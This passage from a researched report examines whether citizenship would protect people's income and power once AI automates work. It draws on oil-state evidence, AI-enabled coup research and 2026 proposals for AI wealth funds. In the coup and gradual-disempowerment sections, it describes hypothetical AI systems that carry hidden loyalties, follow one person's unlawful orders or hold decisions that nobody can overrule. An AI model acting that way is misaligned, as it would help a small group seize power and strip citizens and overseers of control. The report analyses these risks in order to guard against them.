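| They feared revolt | It weakens if surveillance improves, but could survive if rebels get drones too |
| Redistribution would cost them little | It reverses if a few people own most of the capital |

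These reasons would not all disappear at once. Von Knebel doubts that drones will fully replace people in the armed forces soon, and thinks taxpayers may keep some influence over decisions about war. But that influence depends mainly on wages. Individual income tax and payroll tax bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of this comes from people's pay. If pay collapsed, the government would have to raise its money from the companies that own the AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the government to make a deal that gives those companies considerable power over government spending.

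An elite would not necessarily take the vote away immediately. People may still have the vote for different reasons than they first got it, and tens of millions would object to losing it. But an elite that no longer needed ordinary people would gain less from democracy and lose more to redistribution, so it would have a stronger motive to weaken democracy and less reason to defend it.

### Losing influence slowly

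*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states can prosper without paying much attention to what most people want. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, because a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials makes decisions more slowly than its rivals.

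Changes in one area make changes in another easier. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for lighter regulation, which helps them automate further. Kulveit and colleagues think even the rich and powerful could eventually lose control if they left so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could safely overrule those systems. In that case, neither citizenship nor wealth would protect anyone.

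Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, described how this could look in the United States in a December 2025 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In her example, elections continue, but biased AI systems run by big technology companies help political parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and see little to complain about. Meanwhile, a small group of people decides foreign policy, what to invest in, and much of what the public reads and believes.

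In this scenario, Americans keep their vote and the income it brings, which non-owners elsewhere may not have, but they lose influence over everything else. The national view would correctly predict their incomes but not their loss of power.

Hadshar also expects money to buy far more power than it does now. A billionaire today can't simply hire a million capable employees, because people take decades to grow up and may refuse to do the work. A billionaire with enough chips could start a million copies of an AI system. Those copies could do the work of the journalists, judges and civil servants who normally keep the powerful in check.

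Carvalho describes a harsher outcome, in which elites stop supporting public education and have no reason to pay for a basic income. He calls it a tail risk, unlikely but terrible. His argument assumes that elites support other people only because they need them, which is probably too bleak, since many rich people already give money to strangers who can do nothing for them. But if ordinary people had to rely on such generosity, it would matter a great deal which rich people ended up in charge.

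Democracies were already in trouble for other reasons. By one count that von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and only about a fifth of democracies that start to decline avoid breaking down. Wealth makes a decline less likely to begin but doesn't seem to help once one is under way. The rich countries that lead in AI therefore have some protection, but they can't count on recovering if they wait too long to act.

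### Losing it suddenly

A small group could also take power quickly. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. A commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag them out, but an AI system built to obey one person would have.

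*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that other people then use and trust. A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The third danger is the closest to present conditions, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have stronger models than they sell, but having a better model for some months is far from enough to take over a country.

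The people best placed to try would start with different advantages. The head of an AI company gets the strongest models first and can influence how staff train them. At SpaceX, Elon Musk doesn't need other shareholders' approval. But company heads have no army or legal authority, and they depend on thousands of employees who could leave or warn the public.

A head of state already commands the armed forces and appoints senior officials. Those people can refuse an unlawful order, which limits the head of state's power, so a head of state has the most to gain from replacing them with obedient machines. Senior military and intelligence officials can work in secret and may control how the government uses AI, which gives them an opportunity to take part in a takeover. They also have a motive to prevent one, because a ruler with enough AI could do without them.

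Citizenship would affect who had these opportunities, because a country's generals, spies and presidents are nearly always its citizens. It would do little for people with no role in the takeover, and an American among them would have no more say over the new rulers than a Canadian would.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that military systems refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Hadshar thinks such checks are useful but narrow. Stopping one group might only make it easier for another to succeed, so she prefers measures that help against many kinds of takeover, such as giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI. Hadshar, Davidson, MacAskill and von Knebel have all been affiliated with one organisation, Forethought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same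 view independently.

### Company against government

If a company and its government fought over control of advanced AI, the government would start with the advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up running the world. The company's own government has far more soldiers and weapons, can monitor it, and can take it over by force or threaten to. A government with its own AI project has no authority above it, but other countries could restrain it by threatening war or by withholding parts that chip factories need.

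Companies have far more money for AI than the federal government does, though. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies also understand their models better than regulators do. A government can take over a dangerous company only if it notices the danger in time, and the evidence may be inside data centres that the company runs.

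The first serious test came in late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and frighten other technology companies. At the time, the armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. In June, the government went further with the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

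These disputes support Forethought's claim that the government can hurt an AI company more than the company can hurt the government. The government could damage Anthropic's business within days, and Anthropic could do nothing comparable in return. But the government stopped well short of taking control of the company. It had a reason to hold back because it was using Anthropic's model in a military campaign. In November, investors still valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Segal thinks Americans have yet to settle whether companies or the state should govern AI. There is less doubt in China, where the Communist Party sets the strategy and companies follow it.

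Carvalho expects governments and AI companies to merge. Governments will want to protect AI models from spies and use them to design weapons, so AI companies could become part of the same network as intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers. If that happened, it would matter less which side had won the earlier disputes, and most citizens would belong to neither side.

Forethought thinks the first AGI project could become a world government, and sees this as one reason for a coalition of democratic governments to lead it rather than a company, whose AI might answer only to its chief executive. It doesn't claim this would be the best arrangement overall. It reasons that avoiding one-person rule matters more than including more countries, because going from one ruler to a democracy of 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding that democracy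 to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. Someone in Nigeria may see this differently, since only the expansion would give them a say.

### How experts rank the danger

In a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, conducted in late 2025, experts rated the severity of power concentration at an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, the fourth highest of 24 risks. The top three all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means very little. When asked which three risks worried them most, 23.5% of the experts included this one. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

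The experts estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%) that the concentration of power would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to 11%. One participant called this perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies developing AI are often in the best position to benefit from concentrated power.

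The study counted large financial losses as catastrophic too, so the 18% is not the chance of a dictatorship. The category also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who worried only about inequality could have given it a high score. The study is good evidence that many specialists consider the problem urgent, but it doesn't show which of the routes above they had in mind.

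### What might keep ordinary people powerful

Governments already support many people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions and care for people with severe disabilities who will never hold a job. On a strict reading of selectorate theory, leaders would support these people only to win votes. Retired people vote, often in large numbers, but governments also pay for the care of children, who don't vote.

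This shows that people can receive support without being useful, but it is weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone is useful. Workers' economic leverage helps protect today's pensioners, because workers would be angry if their parents went hungry and most expect to grow old themselves. Full automation would take away that leverage. The nearest existing comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue.

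People can also have power because they can cause trouble. Von Knebel notes that rebels needn't be able to win, as long as putting them down would be expensive. Strikes would lose their force under full automation, but crowds could still fill a capital or block the road to a building site. AI might make protest easier to suppress, since cameras and software could identify organisers early and machines wouldn't sympathise with the crowd. Cheap autonomous weapons could make ordinary people harder to suppress if they spread widely, though terrorists and criminals would get them too. This sort of power depends more on where people are than on their citizenship. A foreigner living in Washington can join a march there more easily than an American in Alaska, who would have to travel thousands of miles.

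More hopefully, powerful people might stop one another. Hadshar accepts that nearly everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including many of today's rich and the staff of companies that fell behind. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon all have reasons to prevent any one AI developer from dominating the others. But people who would all lose don't always act together. Events may move too fast, or the danger may be hard to tell from ordinary corruption. Some who could resist might accept a large payment instead. A standoff between a dozen companies and government departments would also protect them before anyone else. Other people would benefit if the rivals competed for public support, but the rivals would have less reason to do so if the public had little to offer.

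Voters, meanwhile, are still using their power. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, an American news site, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

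The votes show that ordinary people can defeat some of the world's richest companies on a question that affects their neighbourhood, but not that voters could control what the companies do with their models. A company that can't build in one town can try another or go abroad. The voters also still had jobs, paid taxes and lived under officials who needed them, so we can't infer from the results how much power voters would have after full automation.

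But Acemoglu and Robinson's account suggests why having the vote now could matter later. British workers in the nineteenth century used a temporary threat to win a lasting right to vote. Voters who still have economic leverage could likewise use it to demand lasting protections, such as legal limits on who may command automated armies or a public stake in AI companies. Those protections would depend on courts, officials and soldiers to keep enforcing them, so it would help to pass them before machines took over that work.

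Citizenship does give people a vote, which money and position don't. An American without savings or a job can vote for the Congress that regulates Anthropic and OpenAI, while a South Korean shareholder can't, however many shares they own. This advantage lasts only as long as elections decide what those companies may do, and not everyone in the country has it. In most of the United States, an immigrant without citizenship who lives next to a planned data centre has no vote on whether it goes ahead, though they pay the same electricity bills as their neighbours.

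## What oil-rich states show about citizens' share of the wealth

Some governments already get most of their money from oil, which few of their people help produce. Oil has paid for free schools and hospitals in Qatar but for very little in Equatorial Guinea. These countries offer some evidence of how rulers treat people whose work and taxes they don't need.

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people's work. Rent here means income above the cost of production, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $75 brings in $65 of rent. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) traces the modern idea to Hussein Mahdavy, who stressed that the rents come from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help generate it.

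### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could put every government in the position of an oil state's government. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments and companies look after ordinary people mostly because they benefit from it. An engineer pays more tax than a farmhand who can't read, so a government that lives on taxes has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts. A government with an oil field gets its money whether or not its people can read, and poor people struggle to make demands of it.

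Once governments depended on AI companies instead of wages for taxes, a power station for a data centre would bring in more revenue than a school. A government that taxed those companies heavily to support everyone else might fall behind rivals that didn't. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. AI doesn't, so Drago and Laine expect its curse to be stronger than oil's.

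Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. If a rich country's revenue began to look like Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

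This argument applies only to governments that can tax AI income. A country without AI companies could lose its wage taxes and have no rent to replace them, which would leave it worse off than an oil state. Political scientists also disagree about whether rulers keep rents for themselves or spend them on generous welfare to prevent unrest.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether its fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the earlier score, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola was in the mid-1990s would score about 1.5 points lower because of that dependence.

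Oil did more harm in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and produces little rent.

Ross had less success in explaining why oil is linked to dictatorship. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, but controlling for reliance on these taxes shrank the effect of oil by only 17%. Controlling for government spending shrank it by 7%, and controlling for military spending shrank it by 6%.

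In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute that oil and authoritarianism are linked. Countries with oil may also differ from others in unrelated ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence of a resource curse. Ross's result was open to the same objection, since he reports in a footnote to his 2001 paper that oil was no longer a significant predictor when he used a similar method.

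Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that Haber and Menaldo are right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 of oil per person at 2007 prices. Foreign companies kept most of the rents from poorer countries until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below the $100 line became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below the line became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and the difference was fivefold with the line at $500.

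Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) uses several measures of democracy and finds no robust long-run effect. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But oil doesn't make them permanent, because Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies while they were major oil producers, as Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

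The case that oil destroys established democracies is weaker. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is reassuring for the United States, although no established democracy has yet had to manage without its citizens' work.

Most AI profits now belong to companies, as most oil profits did in 1960, before the change in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to democracy grows when rulers control the money. A government that took over its AI companies could share the profits with everyone, but it would also have the kind of income that has helped dictators stay in power.

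### Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it discovered oil in the 1960s. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it already had capable officials, a press that examined what they did, little corruption and working courts. Norwegians could therefore insist that the state save the oil money for them in its sovereign wealth fund.

However, Norway is a weaker test of the intelligence curse than it seems. If oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, the government still gets most of its money elsewhere, much of it from taxes on pay and spending, so Norwegian politicians have never been free to ignore workers.

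Alaska pays some of its oil wealth directly to residents. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it, and has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. State law sets the amount by a formula. Steffens, in *Calculating the permanent fund dividend*, explains that the calculation starts with the income the fund has actually received, such as share dividends, interest, rents and gains on assets it has sold. The state adds up five years of this income, takes 21% of the total, halves it and divides the result among everyone who qualifies. Leaving out some small deductions, that is

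Dividend = (0.21 × five years' income ÷ 2) ÷ number of recipients

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the formula would set aside $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people.

The state hasn't followed this formula for a decade. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the dividend's funding. A state senator sued, and Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. The court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" like other programmes (quoted in iNFOnews). The Juneau Empire (2024) reports that arguments over the dividend's size had dominated every legislative session since 2016.

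| Year | Payment per person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices, with an energy payment included |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Energy payment included |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Lowest ever after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 energy payment included |

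The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Someone who collected every payment from 1982 to 2024 would have received $52,831.

For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full legal dividend of about $3,650 per person. Sabbatini, in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*, reports that this would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. The state House voted for $1,500, the Senate cut that to $1,000, and the two agreed to add $200 for energy costs. KSTK (2026) explains that the extra $200 was meant to share the windfall from higher oil prices caused by the war between the United States and Iran. The Miami Herald reports that the compromise passed the House by only 21 votes to 19 because the Republican minority wanted larger payments.

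Alaska's Permanent Fund holds $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each resident, and its yearly transfer provides about two-thirds of the revenue that the state can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). Alaskans get part of their share through public services such as schools and police, and they pay no state income tax. But a smaller dividend hurts poor families most, while people with high salaries gain most from having no income tax. Alaska's democracy has kept the oil money in public hands without protecting any particular person's payment.

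The dividend depends on residence more than citizenship. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Immigration* page, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can qualify as well as citizens. A Filipino nurse with a green card in Anchorage can collect it, while an American living in Ohio can't. Foreigners on temporary visas generally can't either, though they may do the same jobs as people who qualify.

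### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In the Gulf, citizenship makes a large difference. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, as are roughly seven in ten in Kuwait. Qataris get free schooling and health care, help with housing, and usually a well-paid government job if they want one. Migrants build the houses, drive the taxis and staff the hospitals. Qatar's minimum wage for them is 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing.

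Spending 4% of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund a year would give each citizen more than $40,000, about twelve times a year's pay at that minimum wage. A Nepali builder may still earn more in Doha than at home, so living in a rich country helps even without citizenship. But unlike a Qatari, the builder loses any claim on the country's wealth when the job ends.

Citizens receive so much partly because there are so few of them. If Qatar's government had $50 billion a year to share, it could give each citizen more than $100,000. If it included all of the country's roughly three million residents, each would get under $17,000. Every new citizen would reduce what the existing ones could receive, so both rulers and citizens have a reason to keep citizenship hard to get.

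Citizens of Gulf states don't control how much their citizenship is worth. Their governments have recently introduced new taxes and cut some subsidies. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between different subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found a clear order of priorities. But the ruling family decides which benefits to protect. Governments can also take citizenship away, as Kuwait has done to tens of thousands of people since 2024, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

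The national view fits the Gulf well in one respect, because a poor Qatari shares in the country's wealth and a skilled foreigner doesn't. But Gulf citizenship also resembles the privileged positions that the positional view describes. A minority holds it, it brings an income without work, and rulers decide who keeps it.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Citizenship has brought much less in Equatorial Guinea, a small central African country that Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare it with Oman. Both were desperately poor around 1970, and both averaged slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014.

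In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. President Obiang's small circle kept control of the oil money, and in 2017 a French court convicted his son, the vice-president, of embezzlement. Closeness to that family predicts an Equatorial Guinean's prospects far better than citizenship does.

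Oman did not share its wealth at first either. It discovered oil in the mid-1960s under Sultan Said, who spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools would encourage rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people", he told British diplomats.

A rebellion began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to take over the whole country. Another group began organising young people in the north in 1969. In July 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution.

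Government spending more than doubled within about a year. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by December, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos could build schools without cutting the army because oil revenue was growing fast enough to pay for both. British diplomats soon reported that rebels were changing sides, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rest.

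### Why some rulers share and others don't

These cases allow a rough test of three explanations. Rulers might share the wealth because voters and courts already constrained them when it came, because there were few citizens to pay, or because they needed to buy loyalty.

| Place | Accountable government before the oil | High oil income per citizen | Organised mass threat to rulers | Shared widely |
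|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alaska | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qatar | No | Yes, extremely | Yes, in the mid-twentieth century | Yes, among citizens |
| Oman before 1970 | No | Rising | Growing | No |
| Oman after 1970 | No | Yes | Yes, until about 1976 | Yes |
| Equatorial Guinea | No | Yes | No, mainly coup plots | No |

Good institutions can explain why Norway and Alaska shared their oil wealth widely, but Oman and Qatar did so without them. Having few citizens can't be enough, because Equatorial Guinea had similar rents per person to Oman and didn't share them widely. The number of citizens does limit how generous a willing government can be. Dividing $50 billion equally would provide more than $100,000 for each Qatari, but less than $1,500 for each of Angola's roughly 37 million people.

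The need for loyalty best explains why some dictators shared the wealth and others didn't. Oman alone is weak evidence, since the ruler and the policy changed at the same time, and British advisers were pushing for schools and clinics. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea worldwide by comparing countries that faced a serious mass movement against the government with a weighted mix of similar countries that didn't. In oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next fifteen years than in the comparison group. Inequality in health and education also fell, though the results for primary schools were mixed.

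They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, whose rulers have less money to buy support. They also found none when the rebels wanted to break away, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. A government may therefore send soldiers to an oil-producing region that wants independence while it builds clinics in the rest of the country.

A ruler who wants peace may also have to share a lot. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. They conclude that payments to individuals prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. A token AI dividend might likewise fail to keep the peace, but only if people could still threaten the government.

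### How AI differs from oil

Oil companies can't move an oil field, so Norway can tax their profits at 78% and still find companies willing to drill. AI companies, by contrast, can build their next data centre in another country and copy their models there. Moving takes time, because data centres need power stations and chips, and a country with many rich customers has some influence over companies wherever they are. Even so, governments may find AI income harder to collect than oil income, and citizens could lose out because the state has too little money to share.

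Oil states still need workers, and in the Gulf most of them are foreign. Under full automation, Qatar could run its hospitals and building sites with machines. Qataris could keep their benefits, which never depended on useful work, but Nepali builders would lose their jobs and their families would lose the money they send home. This would widen the already wide gap between citizens and migrants.

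Oil income also depends on foreign buyers, many of whom buy fuel with their wages. If wages disappeared everywhere, AI companies would have to sell mainly to one another, to governments and to people with capital. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers. Rulers would then have one less reason to care whether people at home or abroad had money to spend.

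Many oil states also rely on foreign armies. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and Britain helped Qaboos keep control of Oman. Protectors can push a ruler to treat people better, as Britain did in Oman, but they can also keep a ruler in power who has no support at home. A country that could defend itself with its own AI would be free of both influences, though one that couldn't might need a protector more than ever.

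The biggest difference concerns force. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect people if rulers had AI surveillance and drones. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, they point out that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the fear has passed. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that the sharing would continue, because cutting benefits gives opponents something to rally around. Oman, for example, kept its schools and clinics long after the army had beaten the rebels.

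But that protection also depends on rulers fearing rebellion. Sultan Said spent three-quarters of his budget on defence and still fell, because his son and his British allies decided he couldn't survive without sharing the oil money. If a ruler had machines that could put down any rebellion, his family and allies would have much less reason to think he needed to share.

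## Payments from AI wealth, and who is entitled to them

If wages disappeared, most people would live on whatever AI profits a government or company passed on to them. In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to distribute these profits, ranging from a gift of one share to public ownership of half the industry. Most of the proposals leave unclear whether foreign residents would get anything.

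### From charity to a kill switch

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the main schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control recipients would have over the capital that supports them. Philanthropy gives them none. With a universal basic income (regular cash for everyone), their only control is electing politicians who tax and regulate the companies. A sovereign wealth fund adds some control because the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own, so they vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

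In the most extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines and could shut them down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho accept that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly. They include it because it would replace workers' current power to withhold their labour by striking with a power to withhold some capital.

| Scheme | What recipients control | How the payments could end |
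|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Donors change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Their vote in elections | Politicians repeal it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their vote, and through it the state's shares | Politicians spend the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares, usually with votes | The owner sells, or the state seizes the shares |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can turn off | Someone disables the switches or takes the machines by force |

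The order is approximate. A state fund that uses its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never vote, and basic capital could consist of non-voting shares.

Control matters most if payments have to last for decades after people have stopped being useful to those who pay. If a government has a 2% chance of ending a basic income each year, the program has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 78% if the yearly risk is 0.5%. A government can end a basic income by passing a budget, but to end basic capital it has to take property from its owners, which is harder as long as courts still work.

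Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich taxpayers already support people who can't work, partly because other rich taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. In theory, this arrangement could last forever. But by the same reasoning, so could one in which robot owners gave money away every year and shunned any owner who stopped, and nobody proposes to rely on that. A shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end either arrangement.

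A government could also pay cash and let people buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would rather spend the money, from a few very powerful owners. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and it can invest in private companies that are closed to them.

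Giving people capital doesn't ensure that they keep it. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would have prevented some of this, but such a rule also stops people from using their wealth in an emergency.

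### Senator Sanders's bill

In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies give half their shares to the federal government. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. It would cover data centres, chips and advanced robots, as well as models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that also has other businesses would have to split off its AI business first.

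A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury for free, so someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. If foreigners own about a fifth of these companies, they would lose about a fifth of what the fund gained, while the payments would go to Americans.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and solvency, and the directors it chose could put those aims ahead of profit.

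The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

The median full-time worker in the United States earned about $63,000 in 2025, so the payment would equal around four days' pay. A family of four would get about $4,100. To replace one median wage for such a family, the fund would have to be fifteen times as large, or more than $100 trillion. A fund that large is conceivable under full automation, but the payment could replace wages only after AI companies had become worth far more than they are now.

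Even $1,000 is uncertain. The bill lets Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Companies that are expanding quickly pay small dividends or none. If the fund received dividends of 1%, it would have $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person, unless it chose to sell shares or Congress found the money elsewhere. Congress could also spend all of it on health care, schools or housing instead. The $7 trillion estimate also uses share prices from before investors had to account for losing half their holdings.

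Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the payments depend on the fund's value. If AI shares halved, each American's payment would fall by about $510 a year.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. The idea of a public stake has support beyond the left. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes President Trump as saying of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution".

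### Offers from companies and their owners

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if its stockholders agreed. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may, but need not, add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. A tenfold rise could bring the fund to 15% of the company if each 50% is measured from the previous step, or to 41% if each is measured from the original baseline.

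Anthropic has proposed putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. At its IPO price, those shares were worth about $56 billion. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $2.8 billion, or $8 for every American or 34 cents for everyone in the world, so the fund could make a difference only to a smaller group. Anthropic mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" and gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem it might address. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the company had not yet decided who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund.

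Anthropic will own its new public benefit fund outright, so the fund is philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's terms, and recipients will have no right to it. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts together account for roughly 20% of Anthropic's stock intended for the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

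Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day, he promised to give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, and called this "the first of many" gifts. Berkowitz (2026) calculates in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* that this would cost about $10.5 billion for 72 million children at $146 a share.

This is basic capital on a tiny scale. A child whose share earned 5% a year would gain about $7 a year. The shares would give children no real influence either, because Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes and owns billions of shares. Unlike Anthropic's fund, though, the plan would give recipients something the donor couldn't take back.

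OpenAI has proposed a public fund rather than one of its own. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the "Public Wealth Fund" would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. Futurism reports that the plan leaves governments and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund, which could invest in many kinds of companies and distribute its returns directly to citizens. The plan doesn't specify the fund's size. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

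By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Investors had valued OpenAI at $840 billion earlier in the year, including the money they were putting in, so 5% would be worth about $42 billion. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of 50%, a fund paying out 5% a year would give each American about $100 annually.

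### Britain and South Korea

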